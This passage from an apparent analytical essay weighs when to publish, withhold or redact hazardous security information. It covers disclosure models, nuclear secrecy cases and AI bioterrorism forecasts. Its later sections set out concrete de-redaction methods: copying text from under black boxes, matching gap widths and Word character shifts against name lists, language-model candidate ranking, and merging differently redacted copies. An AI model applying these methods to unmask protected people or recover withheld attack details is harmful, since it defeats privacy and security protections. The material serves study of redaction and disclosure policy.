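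The result depends on which side is better at searching for weak points. If the government finds and fixes them much faster, terrorists do best by attacking early, and they hit valuable targets less often. If terrorists search much better, any release does harm. Between these extremes, release becomes more worthwhile as the government's advantage grows. The result also depends on the government being able to defend known weak points better than unknown ones, and on terrorists preferring targets nobody has thought to defend.

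For example, two researchers used published data on fingerprint readers to study fingerprint checks at the American border. They found that terrorists could get through by making their prints harder to read, and that scanning more fingers of people with poor prints would improve the system even if terrorists knew exactly how it worked. The program's managers had never considered this weakness, so they could not have known whom to ask about it.

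Shapiro and Siegel used the same reasoning to defend the milk supply study that Boyd criticised. The researchers had presented the weaknesses to government and industry months before publication, and the remedies were relatively easy. Shapiro and Siegel argue that the health department's objection made sense only if the department knew that the industry still hadn't acted. Boyd is right that the study saved attackers work, but a failure to act on a private warning is also a reason to publish, because public pressure may be the only way to get the problem fixed.

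In their model, releasing target-specific information has two opposite effects. It makes terrorists more likely to know about the target, but it usually makes an attack less likely to succeed, because more people can help protect the target. In an invented example, terrorists who know about a chemical store succeed in attacking it half the time without release. With release, they certainly know about the store, but better protection cuts their success rate to 30%. Release therefore lowers the overall chance of a successful attack from 40% to 30% if there was an 80% chance that they already knew, but raises it from 10% to 30% if there was only a 20% chance. It reduces the risk only when the chance that they already knew is above 60%.

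In one of their examples, anyone can see the warning labels on railway wagons that carry toxic chemicals near the Capitol in Washington, so terrorists learn little from discussion of the danger. In another, if the swabs used at airports missed a certain explosive, terrorists would need serious research to find out, so the government should keep that secret. The government should also be more willing to release information if it has money to spend on protection, because the information helps it spend that money well.

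When there are several targets, better protection at one may send attackers to another, so a release that makes one site safer can do harm overall if the next site is more valuable. In the controller case, if every plant closes the risky connection, some attackers will give up, but others could look for a flaw in a different device. The defender benefit should count only harm that is prevented rather than moved elsewhere, so 0.3 may be too high here as well.

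Shapiro and Siegel doubt that restricted sharing can achieve as much as openness. Restricted sharing works better when the information concerns a specific target, because the government knows whom to warn. But the target's owner may not want to pay for the defence. After the September 2001 attacks, the American nuclear regulator rewrote the list of threats that power plants must be able to defeat. It left out some weapons described as threats in intelligence assessments, because the industry thought defending against them was too expensive. A controller manufacturer could ignore the six pages for the same reason, and the defender benefit of restricted sharing would then be close to zero.

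They also surveyed 186 American homeland security officials and found that 67% thought secrecy had increased since 2000. Nearly all said that protection had more resources than before, and 79% said that terrorists knew more about possible targets. Under the model, both changes favour more openness. The officials' own interests may partly explain the reported increase in secrecy. Officials are rarely blamed when a weak point goes unprotected because they kept it secret, but 53% thought a political backlash very likely if information were released about a weak point that terrorists later attacked.

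The survey covers graduates of one training programme, and 38% of those invited replied, so it is weak evidence about officials in general. The model shows that release can improve security, but not how often it does. Shapiro and Siegel think society nearly always analyses information better than terrorists do. This is plausible if the attackers are a small group in hiding, but less so if a well-funded government agency is attacking waterworks.

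### Published text cannot be recalled

A holder who withholds a report can still publish it later, but she can't withdraw it once it's published because strangers will have copies. The table omits this difference because it shows each option as a one-time decision.

Suppose she isn't sure how useful the six pages are. They are equally likely to raise the chance of an attack to 5% or leave it at 1%. The average is still 3%, so publishing still has an expected harm of 15 and withholding 12. But suppose she can learn which is true from three months of tests. If she waits, she can publish if the pages turn out to be harmless, for an expected harm of 5, and keep withholding them if they turn out to be dangerous, for 14. The average is 9.5, which is lower than the expected harm of committing to either option today.

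If she starts with restricted sharing, the same calculation gives 8.8. The approved readers can begin work at once, and they may be best placed to run the tests. But she can only partly reverse the sharing, because she can't make them forget what they have read.

These figures leave out any harm during the three months, when plants that could have protected themselves don't know about the flaw. If attackers are already using it, waiting could cause more harm than it prevents. Waiting is also pointless if she learns nothing from it. Navaie's proposal for AI safety research addresses this by requiring a re-evaluation date or condition for every restriction, so that a temporary decision doesn't become permanent because everyone forgot about it.

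A document can also become more dangerous after publication. Lewis and colleagues advise holders to consider likely future hazards as well as present ones, since a technique that is expensive today may soon be cheap. GPT-2 is a small example. Some people argued that it was safe to release because nobody could easily direct what it wrote, but research soon began to remove that limitation. A holder who had released it for that reason could not have undone the release.

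Hazards can also shrink. Once every plant has installed the patch, for example, she can publish what she withheld. The option to publish later favours caution while she is uncertain. Lewis and colleagues also favour caution, because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. They warn that late attempts at secrecy can backfire, since a public argument over whether to suppress a paper draws attention to its contents. She should therefore be cautious from the start, before the first draft circulates.

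### Are the inputs only guesses?

One objection is that nobody knows the chance of an attack on a waterworks, so multiplying it by other unknown numbers gives an answer that looks precise but is baseless. The US Department of Homeland Security had this problem with a large assessment of bioterrorism risk that it completed in 2006. The assessment covered 28 disease agents and used probabilities supplied by dozens of experts. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found that it contained mathematical mistakes and that its models were far more detailed than the data could support.

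Several members of the committee behind that review went further in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), objecting that the department had treated terrorists like earthquakes, with a fixed probability for each step. Had experts done the same before September 2001, they would have multiplied a small chance of attackers choosing the World Trade Center by a small chance of their choosing aircraft, and dismissed the result. Real attackers look for the plan that works best. The example is a little unfair, since a low probability for one plan doesn't make the total for all plans low. But attackers do adapt, and a model that ignores this can give badly misleading results.

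The controller example has the same weakness, because it fixes the chance of an attack in advance. Parnell and colleagues recommend models that, like Shapiro and Siegel's, work out how an attacker would respond to each defence. A holder with a few days to decide can't build one, but she can ask how a sensible attacker would respond to each option and adjust her numbers.

Even careful estimates of such risks are very uncertain. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) used six inputs to estimate the chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. He put it at 0.15% a year today, and at about 1% if AI systems greatly improved people's laboratory skills and attack planning. His estimate of expected deaths today ranges from 146 to 35,000 a year.

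The relative increase varied much less. His estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose about sevenfold. The median estimate of 11 experts and forecasters rose sixfold, from 0.1% to 0.6%, but their agreement is not fully independent because they were reviewing his analysis. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median estimate of 46 experts rose fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, for an AI system that matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. This is encouraging for the controller example, where the ranking depends on the ratio, not the absolute chance.

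But people can agree on a ratio and still be wrong. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices attempted tasks in a biology laboratory. The median forecasts were that 12% would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with language models, a little more than double. Both figures were too high, and the trial found no clear advantage from using the models. Virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, and people with a record of accurate forecasting came closest.

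Experts have erred in the other direction too. Most of those in the earlier survey expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and a partner found that an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025. A holder therefore can't correct expert forecasts by always adjusting them in the same direction. After the forecasters in the novice study saw the result and each other's answers, their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak covered a noticeably narrower range, although that doesn't prove the new estimates are accurate.

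The inputs are too rough for the difference between 9.8 and 10.9 to justify choosing restricted sharing over redaction. The holder can instead use the model for *break-even analysis*, which means working out how large an unknown number would have to be to change the decision. The White House budget office recommends this where agencies can't put a value on important costs or benefits, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018). RAND's *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* applied it to a rule on travel documents at American land borders, because the data were too poor to estimate the rule's benefits directly.

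The IADC Lexicon's *Break-even Analysis* gives an example of a security policy that would pay for itself only if it made attacks a hundred times less likely. Officials thought such a large reduction improbable and rejected the policy, without having to determine how likely an attack was.

The researcher can treat the controller report the same way. She only needs to know whether the recovery probability is likely to exceed 0.29. She could give the redacted version to a skilled colleague who hasn't seen the original and ask him to work out the missing commands. If he manages it in an afternoon, any capable attacker is almost certain to recover them too. Redaction would then match withholding only if the 24 pages averted 60% of the harm, and she can ask the plant engineers whether that is plausible.

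## What readers infer from a redaction they can see

In the controller example, a visible gap raised the chance of an attack from 1% to 1.2% even if nobody recovered the six pages. The increase comes from what readers can infer from the gap itself. A reader who sees a black bar knows where the hidden text was, roughly how long it was, and that somebody who had read it thought it worth hiding.

In *The Problem of Redaction*, Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, calls redaction "rather generous" from a security point of view (Wellerstein, 2013). The reader often gets the context of the secret, can see whether the censor took out a word or a whole page, and knows which parts of the document to concentrate on. A stray preposition next to a gap can even show whether the missing word is singular or plural. One of Wellerstein's examples is the physicist Hans Bethe's 1952 memorandum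 on the history of the American hydrogen bomb programme. The public version has the word DELETED stamped where censors removed text.

Clues like these sometimes let readers recover the missing words, but a redaction mark can help an attacker even when they don't. A foreign weapons designer who never learned the words under Bethe's stamps could still see which parts of the history American officials wanted to protect. Bostrom warns that this may lead an adversary to put more effort into an idea. The extra effort the idea deserves depends on how selective the censor is.

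### What a mark is worth to an attacker

Suppose a long survey describes 1,000 methods of attack, each under its own heading, and a reader thinks that 2% of them are potent. The censor removes 80% of the potent methods. Out of caution or by mistake, he also removes 5% of the harmless ones. He leaves all the headings in place. (These figures are made up.)

The censor has then removed 16 of the 20 potent methods and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The reader sees 65 marks, and 16 of them hide something potent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

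chance that a marked method is potent = (0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.016 / 0.065 ≈ 25%

A reader who can see the redaction marks has to investigate about four methods to find a potent one, instead of about 50, even though he hasn't read any of the removed text.

The censor can weaken this signal by redacting more harmless material:

| Share of harmless methods redacted | Harmless methods lost to readers | Total marks | Chance that a marked method is potent |
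|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49 | 65 | 25% |
| 10% | 98 | 114 | 14% |
| 40% | 392 | 408 | 4% |
| 80% | 784 | 800 | 2% |

In the last row the censor treats harmless and potent methods alike, so a reader learns nothing about a method's potency from seeing it redacted. But legitimate readers lose four-fifths of the survey. The first extra cuts are the most worthwhile, because going from 5% to 10% removes only 49 more methods and nearly halves the figure. Each later step removes more methods and lowers the figure by less.

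Censors have sometimes removed every instance of one kind of information from a document. Wellerstein shows an archive copy of the record of a 1947 meeting of government nuclear advisers, from which someone cut every raw number with a craft knife. This keeps readers from telling which numbers mattered, but it also leaves historians without any of them.

If a reader already thought a particular method had a 50% chance of being potent, the same mark would raise that to 94% under the narrow policy. A redaction can therefore make a skilled attacker nearly certain of a hunch, while a novice who sees the same mark still has a 75% chance of wasting his time.

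Real censors are less consistent than the one in the example. Wellerstein reports a case that the National Security Archive found, in which reviewers judged the same paragraph safe to release in 2001, secret in 2003, safe again in 2007 and secret again in 2012. He considers such differences normal when many people apply a long list of rules to borderline cases. If reviewers often redact harmless text, each redaction is weaker evidence of danger, so inconsistency gives some of the protection of wide redaction. But it is a bad way to get that protection, because readers can combine differently redacted copies to recover hidden text.

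In the controller report, the researcher would gain little by also removing the wiring diagrams and the test results, because anyone who reads 24 pages about a serious flaw will still expect the missing pages to contain the method of attack. Redaction marks reveal the most in long documents that cover many possibilities, where the attacker's main problem is choosing among them.

### When silence makes people suspicious

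Economists have studied a similar inference in markets where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers can't gain by hiding bad news if buyers consider why a seller would withhold information.

Suppose every manufacturer of controllers has a security score from 1 to 5, with all five scores equally common. Each may publish its score or keep quiet, and buyers can check any published score. If everyone kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, which is 3, so the manufacturers with a 5 publish. The rest now average 2.5, so those with a 4 publish too. The silent manufacturers then average 2, so those with a 3 publish, and the 2s follow for the same reason. Only the 1s are left, and buyers correctly treat silence as the worst possible score.

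Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that this chain breaks if buyers don't know whether a seller has anything to disclose. Suppose half of the manufacturers have never had their controllers tested, and the untested controllers are as good on average as the tested ones. Of 100 manufacturers, 50 are silent because they have no score, and ten have each score from 1 to 5. If those with a 1 or a 2 also stay silent, there are 70 silent manufacturers, and their average is (50 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 70, or about 2.6. A manufacturer with a 2 does better by staying silent, and one with a 3 does better by publishing, so nobody has a reason to change. Buyers assume that even a manufacturer with a 1 is only slightly below average, because they can't tell it from an untested one.

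When a redaction is marked, readers know that the document's holder has the missing passage and could have shown it. If the passage were harmless, she could end their suspicion by restoring it, so the passages that stay hidden tend to be dangerous.

The comparison is inexact because a manufacturer loses nothing by publishing a good score, whereas a holder can't reveal a moderately dangerous passage just to prove that it isn't worse. Readers should therefore infer that a hidden passage is probably dangerous enough to hide, not that it is as dangerous as possible. Holders also redact for reasons unrelated to danger, such as privacy or embarrassment, which weakens the inference further.

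Withholding a document silently resembles Dye's case. Most security researchers have no unpublished report on an industrial controller, so nobody learns anything from one researcher's silence on the subject. Silence protects her only while she might plausibly have nothing to report. If she announces a conference talk on controllers and then cancels it, the audience can infer that she is withholding something, as in the first case. A whole group of experts can reveal the same thing by ceasing to publish on a subject.

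*H-bomb headaches* (Wellerstein, 2015) describes a policy that the Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled American nuclear weapons work after the war, adopted soon after it was founded. The commission generally answered outsiders' speculation about secret matters with "no comment", because it thought that telling someone he had hit on classified information would itself reveal a secret. The policy works only if officials apply it to right and wrong guesses alike, and they sometimes slipped, saying "no comment" about one paragraph of an article but not about another. A commenter under the post adds that people often take a refusal to confirm or deny as confirmation, because those who keep secrets are less careful about denying false claims than about confirming true ones.

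Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a laboratory game to test whether people infer bad news from silence. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then had to act on the information or on its absence. The researchers also asked the players about their beliefs. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and how much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act. Those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback on how they had done.

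So senders could gain by hiding bad news, contrary to Grossman and Milgrom, because many receivers gave them the benefit of the doubt. Readers of a redacted document may also infer less from a mark than they should. But players in a simple game are probably a poor guide to an intelligence service, whose analysts read redacted documents for a living and often find out later whether they guessed right. The people most likely to draw the right conclusion from a redaction may therefore be the people it was meant to keep uninformed. A plant engineer who reads one security report a year is much more like the receivers without feedback, and readers like this, who need protection, tend to assume that all is well.

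### The sentence that disappeared from the Smyth report

The Smyth report is a good test of what a careful reader can do with an unmarked edit. The physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth wrote it during the war. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, released it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011). The physicist Frank von Hippel says it was meant to show journalists and the project's staff where the limits of secrecy lay. Officials had judged that they couldn't keep secret the basic science or basic information about the huge factories that made plutonium and enriched uranium. Groves wanted to protect the details. Some people objected at the time that the general picture was more useful, because anyone who began with the right approach would work out the details.

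The Army printed only about 1,000 copies of the first edition. In September, Princeton University Press published a new edition with scientists' full names in place of their initials and a few small additions. It also left out, with no sign of the cut, a sentence on "poisoning", the tendency of some fission products to interfere with the reaction that creates them. The sentence described how an unforeseen effect of this kind had very nearly prevented the reactors at Hanford, which made the project's plutonium, from operating. Groves had considered the subject a borderline secret while Smyth was writing and had let it through, but officials later had second thoughts.

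In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish examined the Russian translation. The translators claimed to have worked mainly from the Princeton edition, and the text was consistent with this, but it also contained, word for word, the sentence missing from that edition. Kramish concluded that at least one Soviet technical expert had studied the report in great detail, and that the Americans had to assume the secret was out.

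His evidence supports the claim that the Soviets had both editions and had noticed a difference between them, but it is weaker support for Liu and Writer's further claim that the Soviets learned from the deletion how much the effect mattered. The translators may have restored the sentence just for completeness. Even without the deletion, anyone planning a reactor would have taken note of an effect that had almost stopped the American ones. At most, the deletion could have revealed that American officials regretted mentioning it.

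Even so, the deletion was unlikely to work. The first edition had been public for weeks and could not be recalled. A reader who later compared several printings found the sentence in two other official versions, the British edition of 1945 and an American government reprint of 1947. The deletion could not hide the sentence from anyone who saw another of these editions, and the Soviet bomb programme was never likely to see only the Princeton one. Such a deletion is worse for the censor than a black bar, because a reader who compares two editions gets the missing words along with a sign that they matter.

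Smyth made other omissions that readers couldn't detect this way. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012) describes a wartime draft chapter in which he had left out numerical constants but written as though he hadn't. The public couldn't compare that chapter with a fuller edition because none had been published. An unmarked cut is much safer if the holder makes it before releasing any version.

### A lawsuit that confirmed the article it tried to stop

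In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, was preparing to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It." On 27 February the managing editor, Samuel Day, sent the article to the Department of Energy with a letter asking it to check the technical accuracy.

The department couldn't comment on the article's accuracy without either confirming a secret or helping the author correct his mistakes. On 1 March its general counsel telephoned the editors to say that the article contained Restricted Data, the legal category for secrets about nuclear weapons. An assistant secretary, Duane Sewell, met them the next day. He assured them that the department wanted to stop only the secret portions and offered to help rewrite these so that the rest could appear. The editor, Erwin Knoll, answered that he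 couldn't believe that a writer with Morland's limited background had so easily uncovered "perhaps the most important secret possessed by the United States", as *The H Bomb Case* quotes him. The officials' objections had unintentionally answered Day's letter asking about the article's accuracy.

At that point only a few people knew the answer. The magazine refused the cuts on 7 March, and the government sued the next day. To win, the government had to persuade a judge that the article was dangerous, which it could hardly do without arguing that Morland had got the design right. Judge Robert Warren agreed and ordered the magazine not to publish. His opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), was public. In it he found that the article was more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than anything in the public literature, and that no correct description of the American type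 of design was publicly available elsewhere. He also quoted a sworn statement by Bethe confirming that the manuscript described the essential design and operation of the weapons. Another witness, in the excerpts published as *The United States vs. The Progressive*, stated that certain lines described the idea behind the first successful American hydrogen bombs, though only in general terms.

Warren noted that the public literature suggested several possible designs. A foreign physicist reading that literature would therefore have had too many candidates and no way to rank them, like the reader of the survey with 1,000 methods. Suppose he gave an amateur's article a 10% chance of describing the real design. Suppose also that the government would go to court over half of all correct articles but only 1% of incorrect ones. News of the lawsuit should then have raised his estimate to about 85%,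 before he read any of the article.

The injunction lasted about six months. Then a newspaper printed a paper on hydrogen bomb design by another independent researcher, Chuck Hansen, and the government dropped the case. According to an EBSCO reference article, it did so because the information had appeared elsewhere. Wellerstein thinks the government was also looking for a reason to drop the case before it lost on appeal. Morland's article came out unchanged in November and became the standard picture of how such a bomb works. Wellerstein describes it as "apparently validated by the government's interest in the case".

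The demand for cuts validated the article's general idea, but not every detail. In a note printed with the article, The Progressive's editors admitted that Morland had since learned of some technical errors in it, so a reader who took the lawsuit as a guarantee of every sentence would have been misled. The editors also claimed that the attempt at suppression had led to the release of far more technical information than the article contained. They were hardly neutral, but the claim is plausible, since both sides had filed many expert statements and people like Hansen had taken the case as a challenge.

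Warren gave the best reason for the department to do more than say "no comment." He didn't think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but he feared that it could help a medium-sized country avoid some dead ends, and he argued that even a delay can matter with such weapons. The government did delay publication by six months. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts to Suppress* reported that Knoll, speaking to the press in September, put the magazine's legal costs so far at $150,000. If the department had declined to comment, the article would have come out in the spring as one freelance writer's theory. None of this shows that the lawsuit helped any country build a bomb sooner or that the injunction delayed one.

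When officials privately ask an author for cuts, few people ever learn that there was anything to hide if he agrees, but the request becomes news if he refuses. Officials should have known from the title of Morland's article that he was more likely to refuse. Warren tried to move the dispute out of public view. At the suggestion of a group of scientists, he offered to appoint five mediators with security clearances to go through the disputed passages with both sides. But he made the offer 18 days after the government had sued, when the public already knew that the government took the article seriously.

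### The same words from an insider

The author's identity also affects what readers infer. Wellerstein describes two articles on the hydrogen bomb that *Scientific American* printed a month apart in 1950. Louis Ridenour, a physicist with no connection to weapons work, wrote the first and could say what he liked. Bethe wrote the second, and the Atomic Energy Commission had several passages removed. Wellerstein calls the removed passages extremely banal, and one repeated a basic point about the bomb's fuel that Ridenour had already made.

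The commission's reasoning was better than it sounds. Readers learned what an outsider believed when Ridenour made the point, but when Bethe made it, a foreign scientist could take it as a sign that the Los Alamos laboratory had looked for an easier way and hadn't found one. A holder who defends a passage as "already public" should therefore ask who made it public. But the commission's cuts became known and gave the magazine excellent publicity, which drew some of the attention the commission was trying to avoid.

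The Department of Energy had the same experience again in 2015, when it asked Kenneth Ford, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb as a young man, to cut about a tenth of his memoir. He refused. After the *New York Times* reported the dispute, the book reached first place in three Amazon categories, including nuclear physics, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015). Bostrom mentions a similar case from the 1980s, when *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

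Such sales are evidence of public curiosity, but not necessarily of interest from people who could build a weapon. Ford's case also shows that a requested cut can be poor evidence that a passage is dangerous. Wellerstein, who had helped Ford find unclassified sources, saw nothing in the book that struck him as still secret. The department's reviewer had to follow an official guide, which required him to object to material that another author had published twenty years earlier. A reader who assumed that the disputed tenth contained the dangerous parts would mostly have been wrong. In the terms of the survey example, the department was redacting harmless passages at a high rate, which gave readers only a weak signal and annoyed them.

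### Marked redactions and unmarked edits

An unmarked edit avoids most of these inferences as long as nobody notices it, because attackers don't see a gap to investigate. But defenders don't see one either, so the controller's manufacturer won't ask for the six pages, and plant engineers may underestimate the flaw.

In the model from the controller example, the marked redaction had an expected harm of 10.9. Suppose an unmarked redaction attracts no extra attackers, so the chance of an attack stays at 1% if nobody recovers the six pages. Fewer people will look for the pages, so suppose the recovery probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The overall chance of an attack is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 3% = 1.2%. If the defender benefit also falls, from 0.3 to 0.2, the expected harm is 0.012 × 1,000 × 0.8 = 9.6. On these guesses the unmarked redaction is slightly better, and stays better unless the defender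 benefit drops below about 0.09.

That calculation covers one report and leaves out trust. If a researcher always marks her cuts, readers can assume that her unmarked reports are complete. Once they find one unmarked cut, they can no longer assume this about anything she has published. Engineers may rely on her advice less, and attackers have a new reason to compare all versions of her reports.

Suppose she will publish ten more reports like this one, with marked redactions, and that the defender benefit of each would fall from 0.3 to 0.2 if the public discovered the unmarked edit. The expected harm of each would then rise by about 1.6, or roughly 16 in total. The unmarked edit reduced expected harm by only 1.3, so it is a bad choice if the chance of public discovery is above about 8%. She may already have shown the full report to some colleagues or sent it to the manufacturer, and anyone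 who has seen 30 pages will notice that the published version has 24. Discovery is less of a concern for a holder who expects to publish only once, from text that nobody else has seen.

Whether an unmarked edit deceives readers depends on what they may reasonably assume. Nobody accuses a textbook's author of lying for leaving things out, but someone who reads a transcript, a set of measurements or an old memorandum relies on having the whole of it. An editor who removes a part and hides the gap deliberately gives that reader a false belief. Smyth's report was a new account written for the public, and it carried a warning that people who disclosed or obtained additional information without permission faced severe penalties. Readers therefore knew there was more, and his original omissions hardly deceived them. The later deletion is harder to defend, because buyers of the Princeton edition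 had every reason to think they were getting the report that the Army had released.

That warning suggests a compromise between the two, where rules don't require a mark at every cut. The holder removes the passages without marking where they were, and adds a general notice that the document leaves out some details. This openly discloses the cuts without revealing where they are. In the survey of 1,000 methods, the holder could remove whole entries with their headings, so an attacker would know that some methods were missing but have no marked list to investigate. A notice doesn't help if a fuller edition is already in circulation, because readers can compare the editions.

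A general notice would hide very little about the controller report, because readers would guess that the commands were missing and could guess roughly where they belonged. The researcher may as well mark the gap and explain beside it how the manufacturer can get the six pages.

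## How removed text is recovered

Replacing the six pages with a marked gap protects the waterworks only while nobody can work out what they contained. The model's 0.2 probability of recovery was a guess. Readers have recovered removed text by finding it still in the file, measuring the gap, comparing copies with different cuts, and inferring the content from the remaining text and other sources. Some of these methods are much easier to prevent than others.

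### Text that never left the file

A PDF, the usual format for released documents, can store text as characters plus instructions for where to draw them. If someone draws a black rectangle over a name, the file still contains the name. A reader can recover it by copying the covered area and pasting it into a blank page.

In December 2025 the US Justice Department released thousands of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Within days, people on social media were recovering blacked-out passages by copying and pasting the text. The Washington Times (2025) reported that this worked on a document from a civil case against two executors of Epstein's estate. In *A case study in PDF forensics*, Wyatt (2025) found that the black boxes he sampled in the new release were sound, because the department had written the black directly into the page image. In the few reports of recovered text that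 he traced, the text came from court exhibits the department had released earlier, although many people blamed the new release.

Such failures are rare but easy to search for. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2023), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, ran a detector over about ten million American court documents. In 710 of them, they found a total of 6,541 names that could still be copied from under black boxes. They also tested 11 popular redaction tools. Two left the full text in place, and their developers have since fixed them.

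Files can also contain other hidden information. PDF software may save a change by adding it to the end of the file, which leaves the earlier version inside. Photographs often include a record of the location and the camera used. Even in the Epstein files, which were soundly redacted, Wyatt found a record of the software and the processing time that ordinary PDF programs don't display. That record was harmless, but the same kind can hold an author's name. He also ran two common inspection tools on all 4,085 files and got different format versions for about 3,600 of them, so he concluded that nobody should rely on a single tool.

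Sometimes the redactor misses a passage. DW's *Epstein files* (2026) describes a transcript of a survivor's testimony in which officials had removed her name everywhere except on the last page, where a lawyer thanked her.

The remedy is to delete the text instead of covering it, then search the finished file for every term that should be gone. Converting each page to an image removes most hidden material, but readers can't search the resulting document. If the holder adds a searchable text layer, she should generate it from the redacted images.

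### The width of the gap

Deleting the text properly still leaves a space where it was. In most fonts an *m* is wider than an *i*, so the width of the space rules out most words.

Suppose a redacted surname comes from a list of 10,000, and a reader can distinguish 400 widths. If the names are spread evenly over the widths, 25 names (10,000 / 400) fit the gap. Context can narrow these down further. If the reader knows that the person works at a company whose staff have 200 different surnames, there is about a 61% chance that no other surname on the staff list has the same width.

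David Naccache and Claire Whelan gave an early demonstration in 2004, using a declassified memo to President George W. Bush. One sentence said that an Egyptian Islamic Jihad operative "told an [blacked out] service" something about Osama bin Laden's plans. They identified the font as Arial, worked out its size and tested every word in a dictionary. According to *Illuminating Blacked-Out Words*, 1,530 words came within three pixels of the right length, and grammar and meaning reduced these to seven. Their best guess was "Egyptian", which they chose over "Ukrainian" and "Ugandan" because Ukraine and Uganda were less likely to have had such information. The memo's "an" was almost enough to rule out those two words, since careful writers put "a" before both.

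Bland and colleagues found that many PDFs reveal more than the width of a redacted name. When Microsoft Word saves a document as a PDF, it shifts some characters slightly to correct small differences between its own layout and the font's true letter widths. The errors add up from left to right along a line, so the shifts after a name depend on the letters in the name. Several redaction tools delete the name but leave the characters around it exactly where they were. Two names of equal width can therefore produce different shifts, in steps as small as 1/6,000 of an inch for 12-point type.

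To measure the leak, the researchers placed names in sentences from the *New York Times*, redacted them and checked which other names would have left the same traces. They assumed that an attacker would use voter records from three states to guess the most common name that fitted. The table gives the chance that this guess is correct when the text is in 10-point type.

| What the attacker uses | Surname, Times New Roman | Surname, Calibri | Full name, Times New Roman | Full name, Calibri |
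|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the gap | 28% | 66% | 4% | 16% |
| Width and shifts (Word 2007–2016) | 59% | 81% | 20% | 38% |

Calibri does worse because its letters vary more in width.

Names in real documents were harder to recover. The researchers attacked 711 redacted names in files released under the Freedom of Information Act. They narrowed the possibilities to a single candidate in only three cases, and the median number of candidates was 494. In more than half of the cases, no name in their dictionary fitted, often because the names appeared in a form that the dictionary didn't include. The researchers describe the method as a way to rule out candidates rather than discover the text. An attacker with a short list of suspects would do much better than they did with a list of American names.

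The method works best on one or two words. It reveals almost nothing about six deleted pages, and little about numbers, because digits nearly always have the same width. Commands removed from the controller report's log lines are easier to recover. Logs usually appear in a font that gives every character the same width, so the gap shows how many characters the missing command has. If the device's manual lists 300 commands and 20 of them have that length, an attacker who owns one of the controllers can try all 20, whereas someone guessing a name needs other evidence to tell which candidate is right.

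Language models help to rank the candidates, although Bland and colleagues found the models available to them too imprecise at predicting redacted words. *Towards Quantifying The Privacy Of Redacted Text* (2024) used a model to generate many complete texts that fitted a redacted one, and proposed judging the redaction by the number, variety and plausibility of those texts. If the model keeps producing the same word, the redaction hides little. Language models also work well alongside width measurements, since a model can propose words that suit the sentence and the width of the gap can eliminate most of them.

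The safest remedy, which Bland and colleagues attribute to the National Security Agency's guidelines, is to replace the sensitive words in the original document with meaningless text, such as "REDACTED", before making the PDF, so that the gap has the width of the placeholder. Scanning the page is less effective. In their test, it reduced the number of distinguishable widths from 2,017 to 377 at 600 dots per inch, close to the 400 in the surname example, and to 252 at 300 dots per inch. If a court or archive doesn't allow changes beyond the redaction itself, the researchers advise redacting the whole line.

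### Copies with different cuts

If two reviewers redact the same document separately, a reader with both copies can see everything except the passages that both reviewers removed. Suppose each reviewer catches 90% of the dangerous passages and their misses are independent. One copy reveals 10% of those passages, and three separately redacted copies together reveal 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Reviewers who follow the same guide will tend to miss the same passages, so the real figure should be lower, but each new copy can still reveal more.

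The National Security Archive (2019) has collected many such cases. Between 2001 and 2012, for example, reviewers alternately released and withdrew the last paragraph of a memo on whether the killings in Rwanda amounted to genocide. The reviewer who restored it in 2007 cut a first-page section on doubts about the size of the death toll. The 2003 copy lacked only the last paragraph, so anyone with both copies could have assembled the whole memo, even without the full release of 2001. In another case, reviewers in 2003 cut General Augusto Pinochet's liking for pisco sours from a biographical sketch that the government had released in full four years earlier.

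During a lawsuit over searches of detainees who met their lawyers, the US government released a declaration by the warden of the Guantanamo Bay prison twice within about a month, with different redactions. It had argued that publishing the full text would help enemies attack the prison. Techdirt's *US Releases Redacted Document Twice… With Different Redactions*, relaying a comparison by Al Jazeera, shows that each copy reveals text redacted in the other. The later copy printed the word "frisk", which had been hidden in the earlier copy's description of the searches. It also hid what happened when a detainee needed the toilet during a meeting, but the earlier copy had explained that the meeting ended and guards took him back to his cell.

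Nothing that readers recovered in these examples looks dangerous. The examples show that the method works, but not that anyone has used it to do harm. The Epstein release exposed more serious material. DW and a German audio laboratory found two versions of a call to an official tip line in the same dataset. In one, the caller's telephone number was bleeped out, but the other included the caller's full name and direct contact details.

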